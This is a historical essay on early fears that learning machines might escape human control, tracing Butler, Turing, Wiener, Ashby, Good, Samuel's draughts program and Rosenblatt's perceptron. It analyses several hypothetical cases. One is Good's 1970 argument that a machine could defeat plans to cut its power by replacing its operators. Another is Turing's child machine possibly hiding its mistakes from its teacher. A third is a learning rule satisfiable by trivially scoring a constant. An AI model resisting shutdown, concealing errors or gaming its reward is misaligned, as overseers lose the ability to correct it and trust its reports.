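# Could a machine that learns from everything it perceives become dangerous? The early fears and what they rested on

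## What does it mean for a machine to learn from everything it perceives?

From the late 1940s, a few scientists argued that humans might one day lose control of a machine that could learn from its surroundings. They included Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose theory of computation underlies the digital computer; Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines; W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who built self-adjusting devices; and I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote a draughts program that learned to play better than he did, thought the fear was mistaken. Newspapers and novelists also took up the idea, usually in a simpler form.

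The argument bundles several claims about what such machines are like. Testing them takes some vocabulary, beginning with the word "learn".

### Learning machines

A learning machine is one whose later behaviour depends on its experience as well as on what its maker wrote into it. A thermostat responds to the room but does not learn, because the same temperature produces the same response in its tenth year as on its first day.

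Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew the line with two kinds of game-playing program. The simpler kind measures a few features of each position it could move to, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and plays the move with the highest total:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here the f's are the measurements and the w's are the weights. If a program has fixed weights, an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use that trick forever. A learning program stops from time to time, reviews its past games, and calculates which weights would have corresponded best to the games it won, as opposed to those it lost or drew. It then plays with the new weights, and the old trick may fail.

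Experience changes the w's in this scheme, while the f's stay as the designer chose them. This distinction helps with a puzzle in Turing's (1950) *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which asks how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. Turing answered that the rules governing learning stay fixed, while learning changes lesser rules with "only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change under it. A modern neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, also has fixed rules and changeable weights, but it can have billions of weights rather than a handful.

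No machine learns from everything it perceives, because people choose its sensors and decide what its learning rule can change. But the early writers did want machines to take in many kinds of input. Wiener pointed out in *Cybernetics* (1948) that a computer's input need not be numbers and could be readings from photoelectric cells or thermometers. Turing considered giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He also distinguished a child's education from its other experience, which no teacher arranges. A machine open to its surroundings would have a great deal of this other experience.

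People have a practical reason to keep giving a machine more kinds of data. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments posted on the web forum Less Wrong, quotes a writer named Cade who in 1966 imagined a government run on a machine's advice. Cade reasoned that restricting the machine's data would make its political and economic decisions worse, but that lifting every restriction would in effect hand the country over to it.

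### Four kinds of learning

Researchers now sort learning by what the machine has to go on.

| Kind | What the machine has to go on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Examples paired with correct answers | A program studies photographs that carry the animal's name, then names animals in new photographs |
| Unsupervised | Data that carry no correct answers | A program sorts a shop's customers into groups with similar buying habits |
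| Self-supervised | Data in which some parts serve as the answers for others | A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it |
| Reinforcement | A reward, meaning a signal that scores the results of actions | A program plays draughts against itself and gains a point for each win |

The boundaries between these methods are loose. Many people count self-supervised learning as a branch of unsupervised learning, since no person writes out the answers. Developers of language models commonly mix the methods. They first train a model to predict a large amount of text, then add supervised examples and rewards.

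In 1950, Turing described reinforcement learning in terms of teaching. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He added that this does not assume the machine has feelings. He had taught a machine of his own a few things this way, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

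Turing also saw a weakness in teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. In modern terms, a yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, so the result of a long game of draughts that ends in a win or a loss gives the learner at most one bit of feedback. A learner that predicts each word in a page of text, by contrast, can check every prediction against the actual word. Self-supervised learning works this way, and it comes closest to a machine that learns from everything it perceives, because almost any recording of the world can supply the correct answers.

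### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

In machine learning, "unsupervised" means only that the data carry no correct answers, not that nobody is watching, as it would for a child. An engineer who runs the customer-sorting program and inspects every group it produces is closely watching unsupervised learning. A bank's fraud detector that retrains itself each night on payments its customers have reported is doing supervised learning, even though it may run for months without anyone looking at it.

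Fears of learning machines often run these meanings together, and the stories are usually frightening because nobody is watching the machine. Wiener's 1960 essay could invite this confusion, though he did not make it himself. The machine he described as slipping out of its maker's full control was a game-player, which could learn from its record of which games it had won. To illustrate the danger, he used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. The broom learns nothing, and the boy nearly drowns because his master, the only one who knows the charm, is away.

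Wiener connected learning with the absence of a master by arguing that a learning machine is hard to watch, even for someone in the room, because it works too fast and by steps that its operator does not follow. That may well be true, but it needs evidence about oversight. The absence of correct answers from the data does not show that the machine is hard to watch.

### Learning that stops and learning that goes on

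Many systems learn only while their makers are training them. The makers gather data, adjust the system's weights by training on it, test the result, then freeze the weights and put the system to use. Companies have generally released language models this way. What a user types affects the replies in that conversation but doesn't change the weights, which change when the company trains a new version.

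Continual learning is learning that continues after a system is in use. Wiener's game-player learns this way, playing for a while and then revising its weights. Most of the machines in the early warnings were also imagined as learning this way, like a growing child or a player who improves from one game to the next.

The difference matters most for testing. If the weights are fixed, people use the same system that its makers tested, although an unfamiliar situation may still bring out something the tests missed. If the system keeps learning, test results describe it only as it was that day. Turing remarked that learned processes never give complete certainty of result, since if they did they could not be unlearnt. He was making a point about fallibility, but good habits can be unlearnt as well as bad ones, so a machine that keeps learning can lose the behaviour that helped it pass its tests.

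### Samuel Butler's machines

The idea that machines will supplant people is older than any machine that learns. According to Taylor and Dorin, the English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand in 1859, and it influenced him greatly. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. In a later preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the people of an imaginary country have destroyed their advanced machines, after a scholar persuaded them that machines would otherwise take their place.

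Butler based his fear on the idea that machines were evolving through human work. They had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, faster than any animal or plant could evolve. He argued that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection does for living things. Each generation of engineers gave machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected that power to become for them what intellect had been for the human race. Over the ages, he thought, people would become the inferior species. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude to machines had already begun.

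The machines in Butler's argument do not learn. Engines in 1863 improved only when people built better ones, not through use. His machines also have no desires. He gave them minds in "a state of perpetual calm" and argued that they would become supreme because people depend on them and cannot stop improving them. He even expected them to treat people kindly, as a sensible farmer treats his cattle, because they would still need people to build and repair them.

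lukeprog puts the letter at the head of the timeline as an early case of machine intelligence threatening human existence. That is a stretch, since the letter in The Press forecasts domestication, under which man would be "probably better off". How far Butler meant any of it is hard to judge in a letter that regrets how remote courtship between steam engines still seems. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, count him among the authors of fiction who saw the risk first.

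Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and both changed his argument. Turing listed the three chapters on machines from *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, with the wrong year, and in 1951 he named the novel again when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. His plan for a child machine, a simple program that teachers educate into an intelligent one, keeps something like Butler's evolution. The experimenter tries one design after another, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. Turing added that each machine also changes during its own lifetime, through teaching.

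Wiener wrote in 1948 that computing machines had made the machine dominance Butler had imagined an "immediate and non-metaphorical problem", although the passage that follows is mostly about wages and the falling value of human labour. By 1960 he had a reason that involved learning. He argued that the machines of Butler's time had only power, while the new ones could think and communicate to some degree, and a few could learn.

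### The argument in six assumptions

Once learning replaces evolution as the ground, the early argument needs six assumptions about the machine:

1. Generality: it can learn about anything, including matters far from the task its makers gave it.
2. Opacity: its makers cannot follow what it has learned or how it reaches its results.
3. Speed: it learns or acts faster than they can respond.
4. Purpose: it acts towards ends that differ from theirs.
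5. Means: it can affect the world.
6. No correction: nobody can stop it or put it right in time.

This is a reconstruction, since no early author states all six and the pieces are spread over more than twenty years. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field, which is generality. He also expected a machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, though still able to predict its behavior to some extent. Wiener warned that machines may work so fast that people understand what one is doing only after it has finished. He had already covered means in 1948, when he noted that a computer's output could drive motors. To illustrate the problem of purpose, he imagined a learning machine that trains on war games and then decides when to fire the missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from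 what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country is lost. Good made the clearest statement about correction. lukeprog quotes him as arguing in 1970 that a plan to cut the power might fail, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

Generality, opacity and speed affect how much a machine can learn and how well people can keep up with it, but they do not by themselves give it a purpose. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to work out from the replies what it would do next. The program was fast and, to an outsider, quite opaque, but nobody would say it had a goal. Making it general as well would produce a very capable predictor, but it would take a separate argument to show that the predictor had aims that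 conflicted with its makers'.

Opacity and speed make a bad purpose harder to catch, so they support the assumption that correction will fail. But they do little to show that the machine has a bad purpose.

That assumption does not require the machine to have a will of its own. A machine can act towards ends that differ from its makers' simply because they described their ends badly. Wiener's plainest example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which follows its instructions and bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than he can sell. It is harder to say whether learning can also make a machine's ends drift, and much of the later dispute depends on the answer.

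Unlike the other assumptions, those about means and correction depend largely on human decisions. Someone has to connect the computer to the motor, and someone stays ready to switch it off. Good replied, in effect, that a clever enough machine would influence who did these jobs.

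## What could the first learning machines do?

People could watch three machines of the 1940s and 1950s improve through experience. Ashby's homeostat, a set of linked magnets, found its own balance. Samuel's program played draughts, and the perceptron, designed by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, learned to sort simple images. How far they support the early fears depends on what each machine could perceive, what it could change in itself, and what it could not have learned from any amount of experience.

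### The homeostat

Ashby finished the homeostat in 1948 at Barnwood House, a mental hospital near Gloucester. He thought that a brain works like a machine, and he built the homeostat to test his explanation of how any machine could come to behave better through experience. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its four units, each with a magnet on top that swings on a pivot. The further a magnet swings from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three. These currents push the other magnets, whose movements change the currents that their units send back.

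How the four magnets move next depends on the settings, which are the direction in which each current enters a unit and the fraction of it that gets through. Under some settings the pushes cancel out, so the magnets settle in the centre and return there if someone nudges one. Under other settings each push makes the next one bigger, and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

Ashby could choose the settings by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch had 25 positions. He took their electrical values from a published table of random numbers, so he had not designed any position to work. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed, and that unit's switch stepped through its positions until the magnet came back.

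Each switch can stand at any of its 25 positions whatever the others are doing, so the number of settings for the whole machine is

25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 25⁴ = 390,625

Time's short article *The Thinking Machine* brought the figure to the public, calling it the number of "possible ways out of discomfort" and attributing it to 27 electrical circuits. Four switches with 27 positions each would give 531,441 instead. The phrase also overstates the number of ways out, since some of the settings make the magnets swing away.

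Ashby called the homeostat's behaviour ultrastability. A stable system returns to balance after a disturbance. An ultrastable system can also change its own settings, dropping any that carry it past a fixed limit and keeping the first ones that do not. He compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot, which levels the wings by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps that roll the plane. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot keeps making every roll worse. In principle, a homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the tilt set its switches moving, and would then step through its settings until one levelled the plane.

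The tests went much as the theory predicted. In one, Ashby ran a single unit and reversed a connection so that the unit drove its own magnet outwards. The first new switch position happened to restore the balance. He reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth worked. He later tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre, a complication he thought of only after building the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that kept the machine steady with the fibre in place.

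To someone who could see only the magnets, these changes would look spontaneous. Ashby pointed out that the magnets and switches together follow fixed rules, and that the positions of all eight determine what happens next. The homeostat is therefore opaque only to someone who can't see the switches.

Ashby's homeostat had nowhere to keep a record of its past successes, because eight positions determined everything it did. When Ashby took the glass fibre away, the settings that had worked with it no longer held the magnets steady. The machine could not recognise a problem it had already solved, so it would search as blindly the hundredth time as the first. It also perceived only the swing of its magnets, so it could not tell a reversed wire from a tilting aeroplane if both produced the same swing.

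Blind search also becomes hopeless as a machine grows. If each unit has an even chance of landing on a good position, and all the units must be right at once, four units would need 16 tries on average and 100 units would need about 10³⁰. Ashby accepted that ultrastability was inadequate by itself, and argued that it needs a system in which some parts can stay still while others change, so that a new adjustment does not undo all the old ones.

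### Samuel's draughts program

Samuel's program kept what it learned. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who had programmed it in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours of "working and indoctrination", which may have included some preparation as well as play. Samuel's figure is safer, since he ran the machine.

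Draughts has simple rules, but nobody could calculate the whole game. Samuel estimated that exploring it completely would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, using a weighted sum of the kind Wiener described. It then worked backwards, on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply with the lowest score for the program. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of 20 or −5, and the replies to another lead to 6 or 4. The program plays the second move, because its worst outcome is 4 rather than −5.

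Samuel first tried learning by storage. The program saved positions from its games, along with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If a later search ended at a saved position, the program could use the saved score. When that score was based on looking three moves ahead, a new three-move search had the effect of looking six moves ahead. The program discarded positions that it rarely used.

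With about 53,000 positions stored, Arthur Samuel's checkers program played a very good opening and recognised most winning and losing endings well in advance. Its middle game hardly improved, because positions there seldom recurred. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice" and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

His second method changed the weights, so that the program could apply what it had learned to new positions. At each turn, it compared the score it had given the board on its previous turn with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight.

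A small example shows how this worked. Take a program with two adjustable features: mobility, the number of moves it has minus the number its opponent has, and centre, the same difference for pieces in the middle of the board. Their weights are 8 and 4, and neither side is ahead in pieces. If mobility is +1 and centre is −1, then

score = 8 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 4

At its next turn the program looks ahead and gets a score of 12, so the first score was 8 too low. Mobility had correctly raised that first score, but centre had wrongly lowered it.

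Samuel's program did not adjust the weights directly. For each feature it kept a number C, between −1 and 1, which tracked how consistently the feature had pointed the right way:

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is 1 if the feature pointed the right way this time and −1 if it did not. N starts at 16 and grows to 256 as the feature gets more use, so each move counts for less. If C was 0.40 for mobility and 0.25 for centre, the new values are about 0.44 and 0.17, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.6 to about 2.5. Under Samuel's rule, a ratio between 1 and 2 made one weight twice the other, and a ratio between 2 and 3 made it four times the other, so the weights are now 8 and 2.

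This is enough to change how the program plays. Suppose it can reach either a position with mobility +2 and centre 0, or one with mobility +1 and centre +3. With the old weights, these positions score 16 and 20, so the program would have chosen the second. With the new weights, they score 16 and 14, so it chooses the first.

To give the program enough practice, Samuel had it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha did badly three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This drastic step was meant to get Alpha out of a dead end, where every small change made its play worse even though much better weights existed.

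Samuel fixed the value of being ahead in pieces instead of letting the program learn it, because this value defined the program's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away. The learning rule rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, which a program could achieve perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel explained in a footnote that the fixed piece value ruled this out.

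In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play went from extremely poor to "better-than-average", but the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Samuel found several causes, including bad play by the opponent, which often misled the program, and new features gaining large weights on too little evidence. After he made changes, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six. He warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during some of the second series.

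Samuel's program could perceive only the positions of the pieces. It could change the weights of its features and, within limits, the features themselves. It used 16 at a time and replaced weak ones from a reserve of 22. But Samuel had written all of them, and he knew of no satisfactory way for the program to invent one. He had also tried and failed to define some of the ideas that expert players used. After 28 games, the version that adjusted its weights still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner of the board.

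More work did not remove these limits. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel described a much stronger program that still could not outplay masters. In an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he recalled that even players below master level had found the later program's weaknesses and led it into positions it handled very badly. By then he thought its improvement was "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method.

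### The perceptron

Samuel had organised his program to learn one thing, and each new task would have needed new programming. Another approach was to connect a network of switches at random and train it by reward and punishment. Samuel thought this should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines.

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a network of this kind. Its sensory units respond to light and send signals to association units through random connections, some of which excite and some of which inhibit. An association unit fires when the excitation it receives exceeds the inhibition by at least a set amount. The association units act on response units, each of which stands for an answer, such as "square". Training changes how strongly the association units act on the response units, while the random connections stay fixed.

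Rosenblatt worked on the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In an article about the project, he wrote that he had assumed from the start that a perceiving system must learn how the world of light, sound and temperature is organised. He wanted a theory of the brain more than a useful device, and called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" (Rosenblatt, 1962).

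His 1958 paper compared several training rules. In some, the experimenter forces the correct response and the active units gain strength. In others, the experimenter rewards right answers and punishes wrong ones. The rule that people now associate with the perceptron makes a change only after an error. In modern notation, it is

new w = old w + η (t − y) x

Here x is 1 if an association unit fired and 0 if it did not, and w is the weight of that unit's effect on the response. The machine's answer, y, is 1 if the weighted sum of the x's is above zero and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is t, and η sets the size of the correction.

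Suppose that 1 means "square" and the machine is shown a square. The first and third of its three association units fire. If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, the sum is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the machine wrongly outputs 0. The error, t − y, is 1. With η at 0.3, the first and third weights each rise by 0.3, to 0.5 and −0.1. The second stays at 0.5 because its unit did not fire. The same square now gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the output is 1. If the first output had been right, t − y would have been zero and the weights would not have changed.

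Correcting the answer for one image can spoil the answer for another, so training goes through the examples many times. Mathematicians later proved that if any set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this rule will find one in a finite number of corrections. But sometimes no such weights exist. Suppose the machine should answer 1 when exactly one of two association units fires, and 0 when both fire. Each weight must then be above zero, but their sum must be zero or less, which is impossible. The perceptron could learn this distinction only if its random wiring happened to include another association unit that helped separate the two cases.

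#### The Navy demonstration

The Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to the press in Washington on 7 July 1958. The purpose-built hardware was still only an idea, so a five-ton general-purpose computer, the IBM 704, simulated the network, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. The New York Times reported the next day that the computer had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty trials.

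In theory, perceptrons could do far more. The Office's Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) explained that a perceptron's responses would be random at first and would gradually become specific to classes of forms, such as clouds, trees and people as well as squares.

Rosenblatt's laboratory built the hardware, the Mark I Perceptron. It took in images through a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) describes how small motors turned dials to change the weights, but only after a wrong answer. The same essay reports that the machine told squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and the letters X and E with perfect accuracy after 20 training examples. These figures come from a personal website, not a laboratory report, so they deserve some caution, but they are plausible because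 the tasks were easy.

Rosenblatt's mathematics helps to explain why such tasks suited the machine. He calculated how well it would classify images it had never seen. If the images were random scatters of dots in arbitrary classes, training would not help with new ones, and the machine would be right half the time. If the images in a class resembled each other, its accuracy on new images would approach its accuracy on familiar ones. Two images resemble each other in this sense if they tend to fire the same association units. In the simplest version, this depends on how much the images overlap on the sensors, so a square and a circle in the same place can be more alike than two squares in opposite corners.

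#### Learning without an instructor

Rosenblatt also had the computer simulate a perceptron that was never given the correct answers. It was shown a random series of images from two dissimilar classes, and the program strengthened whatever response occurred, right or wrong. The strengths also decayed in proportion to their size. Rosenblatt reported that the network came to give one response to the first class and the other response to the second. He called this early case of unsupervised learning "spontaneous" concept formation.

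Similar images probably fire many of the same association units, so once an image has strengthened its response, others like it tend to produce that response too. Rosenblatt considered the experiment a success, but he gave it only a paragraph, without figures, and said he hoped to publish the details soon. The result was also narrower than "concept formation" suggests. Rosenblatt had chosen two classes that the network's wiring could separate, and the network attached no meaning to its two responses, so a person had to check which one went with squares.

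Rosenblatt openly acknowledged the perceptron's limits. It could learn to name an object's colour if the object was on the left and its shape if it was on the right. But naming the object to the left of a square was generally too hard for it, because the answer depends on a relation between two objects. He thought this would need a system "more advanced in principle".

The perceptron was harder to inspect than the other two machines. Samuel could see which features his program relied on most because it regularly printed them with their weights. A perceptron spreads each thing it has learned over a large share of its association units. Rosenblatt predicted that removing some of these units would slightly weaken all the machine's skills without much affecting any single one. Someone could read every weight in a perceptron and still not find where it stored "square".

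### The distance to a general learner

None of these machines meets the assumption of generality, the first of the six that the early argument needs. The Mark I could receive only patterns of light on a small grid of 400 sensors. If each sensor is either on or off, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But no amount of training on them would have let the machine learn that it was in a laboratory in Buffalo or that somebody could switch it off.

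People had also decided what counted as success before the learning began. Ashby set the angle at which the homeostat's relays closed, Samuel fixed the value of a piece, and the perceptron's trainers supplied the right answers. The experiment without an instructor had no right answers, only a rule that strengthened whatever the network did. Experience could make each machine better or worse by its fixed standard, but it could not change that standard.

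A general learner would need to form new features when its old ones left out something important. Samuel's program could only choose from the features he had listed. The perceptron came closer, since its association units responded to random combinations of sensors instead of ones a person had picked, but training could not improve those combinations. Later neural networks also adjust the connections that determine such combinations, which lets them build features from experience. Samuel expected general-purpose learning to come from networks, but after comparing the networks engineers could build in 1959 with animal nervous systems, he concluded that practical devices were still a long way off.

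## Why did Turing, Ashby and Good expect learning machines to outgrow their makers?

Turing, Ashby and Good had no example of a general learning machine, but all three expected machines to surpass the people who built them. Turing expected this to happen through education, Ashby through selection from random variation, and Good through machines that design other machines. They explained how a machine could become more able than its maker much better than they explained why the maker would then lose control.

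### Turing's schoolmaster

Turing gave his fullest account of a machine's education in a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. A panel discussed each week's guest talk, and *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, an introductory note to Turing's talk, lists the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi among the regular panellists. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) questioned the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you."

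He wanted to teach a machine partly because programming one in full would take too long. In 1950 Turing had guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play his imitation game, in which it tries to pass as a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate sixty people would need fifty years:

1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

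Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that programmers could write a machine like it and leave the rest to a teacher.

The machine in the 1951 talk has a typewriter but no hands or feet, so it spends most of its time on games such as chess and Go. Its memory lists, in chronological order, everything people have said to it, everything it has said, and every move it has made. It also keeps what Turing called indexes of experiences. One might list each word the machine has met and when it occurred, and another might do the same for patterns of pieces on a Go board. Later the memory would also include parts of the machine's past states, so that "it would begin to remember what its thoughts had been".

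To make a choice, the machine looks up the features of its present situation in the indexes and finds what it did before and how that turned out. These records may disagree. Suppose a Go position has three features the machine has met before, and attacking turned out well with two of them and badly with the third. Turing thought a crude rule would do at first, such as following the majority, so the machine would attack. He expected that, very late in its education, the machine would have used an index to investigate the rule itself and perhaps found a much better one. Samuel's program could adjust its weights but not the rule for adjusting them.

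To look up good and bad outcomes, the machine needs a way to tell them apart. Turing proposed giving the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In a 1948 report, he had suggested that pleasure signals would tend to fix the machine's present character and that pain signals would make settled features variable again. The homeostat was similar in that its switches moved only when a magnet had swung too far.

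Over time the machine would also learn to treat other conditions as desirable or undesirable because they had regularly accompanied pleasure or pain. The schoolmaster's angry words might become so ominous that he no longer had to "apply the cane". Turing mentioned this as a convenience for the teacher, but it also means the machine's ends could differ from the schoolmaster's. The machine could avoid angry words by playing better or by keeping quiet about its mistakes, and a schoolmaster who sees only what the typewriter prints may not be able to tell which it is doing.

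In 1950 Turing considered another kind of child machine, with a complete system of logic built in. When the teacher types "Do your homework now", the machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. It also holds as a fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the order to do its homework, and it is built to act on any order that it classes as well established. Some orders would come from the machine itself, such as a rule to stop using a method once a quicker one is known. The machine's obedience to its teacher depends on the single stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true. Turing did not discuss what would happen if a mistake by the teacher gave the machine evidence against that proposition.

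#### The random tape

Turing wanted every machine to have a tape of random 0s and 1s and to use them in making choices. Experience would then not completely determine how the machine turned out. The experimenter could also fake some of the digits to steer the machine's development. If he forces ten choices and gets a good machine, then about one in

2¹⁰ = 1,024

machines with honest tapes would make the same ten choices and develop at least as far. Turing admitted that the claim was loose, because nobody can measure "degree of development" exactly and the steered machine might have been lucky in its other choices.

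Turing's 1950 paper gives a further reason for the random element. It describes learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". A systematic search can waste a long time in a region that contains no solutions. If many kinds of behaviour would satisfy the teacher, random trials will probably find one sooner.

#### What the teacher does not know

A sceptic could object that the builder had arranged the lessons to assemble a machine he had already planned. Turing agreed that this would be cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside. To prevent it, he proposed that the machine be taught by a competent schoolmaster who was forbidden any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. The mechanic who built the machine could not teach it. He could keep it running and, if he suspected a fault, return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat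 the lessons from there.

In his 1951 talk, Turing proposed keeping the schoolmaster ignorant of the machine's workings only to test the mechanic's good faith, and he said nobody would bother with this rule in the experimental stages. In his 1950 paper he had made a separate prediction about learning itself, that a teacher will often not know what goes on inside the pupil. He expected this to hold most strongly late in the education of a machine that had grown from a well-tried design. He contrasted such a teacher with someone using a computer for calculation, who tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment and manages it only with a struggle.

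Turing also thought that the kind of ability he wanted would bring surprises and errors. He argued that mathematicians inevitably make mistakes because they can sometimes hit on an entirely new method, and that the most reliable people seldom find one. If he was right, a maker who wants a machine to surpass its teachers must accept that it will sometimes go wrong.

### From a clever pupil to a machine in control

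At the end of the 1951 talk, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing argued for two of the six assumptions the early argument needs, generality with his plan of education and opacity with his remark about the teacher. The assumption of speed has weaker support. In 1950 Turing noted that the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. He also assumed that educating the machine would take roughly as much work as educating a child. Fast parts don't help much while a human does the teaching, so the machines would pull ahead only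 when they could learn without a human teacher, perhaps through their conversations with each other.

Turing's conclusion depends on the other three assumptions, which he left unsaid. The first is that a grown machine would want something its teachers did not. He gave no reason why it would, and the schoolmaster holds the pleasure and pain keys. The second is that the machine could affect the world by more than typing, its only means of doing so in the talk. The third is that the mechanic would lose the power to return the machine to an earlier state, and Turing did not explain why he would.

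The reference to Butler suggests one way to fill the gap. Turing's machines could take control as Butler described, through people's dependence on them and without any wish to rule. Officials and employers would follow a machine's advice because it was better than their own judgment, and would eventually be unable to check it. This reading fits Turing's joke that intellectuals were probably wrong to fear for their jobs, since they would have plenty to do in keeping up with the standard the machines set. It explains how people might lose control, but it does not show that they would be worse off.

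It is hard to tell how seriously Turing meant the sentence, because he introduced the whole passage "for the sake of argument", in between jokes. He was more measured in another BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, first broadcast on 15 May 1951. It went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual station, where a typical broadcast in 1949 had drawn about 90,000 listeners, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). Turing said he did not know how to program a machine to think, but believed that the process "should bear a close relation to that of teaching".

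Turing went on to say that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep machines in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity. Hardly anyone would deny that this could happen in theory, but nobody worries about it because people have lived with pigs and rats for a very long time without the animals becoming much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer and would almost certainly come within a thousand years, if it came at all. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

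Turing's comparison of machines with pigs works because it concerns the rate of change. Pigs' descendants might need millions of years to overtake people, whereas an engineer can build a better machine within a few years of the last one. The comparison doesn't give machines any more motive to take over than pigs have. Turing also accepted that turning off the power might keep machines under control, in which case the main harm would be to human pride.

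At least one listener took the talk as a claim about the meaning of "thinking". Jones found a review by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly. Armstrong wrote that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine but was not frightened by it. He objected that calling a machine's operations thought defines thought as a mechanical process. This objection does little to answer the warning, because a machine could outdo people at planning or persuasion whether or not anyone called what it did thinking.

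### Ashby's case for a machine that exceeds its designer

Turing pointed out in the 1951 talk that it is easy to build a machine that will eventually print every possible statement. Its output would be worthless, because it would print true and false statements about equally often. Ashby built a theory of intelligence on the same observation.

In 1952 Ashby published a paper titled *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* According to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers with an editor's introduction, the paper took on an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby replied that a machine can show more if it is built to use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then both the person who built it and the environment it learned from.

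The introduction adds that computers do outplay their programmers, and mentions a backgammon program that had just beaten the world champion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a machine can beat its programmer simply by calculating faster, as a pocket calculator does at long division, without having learned anything.

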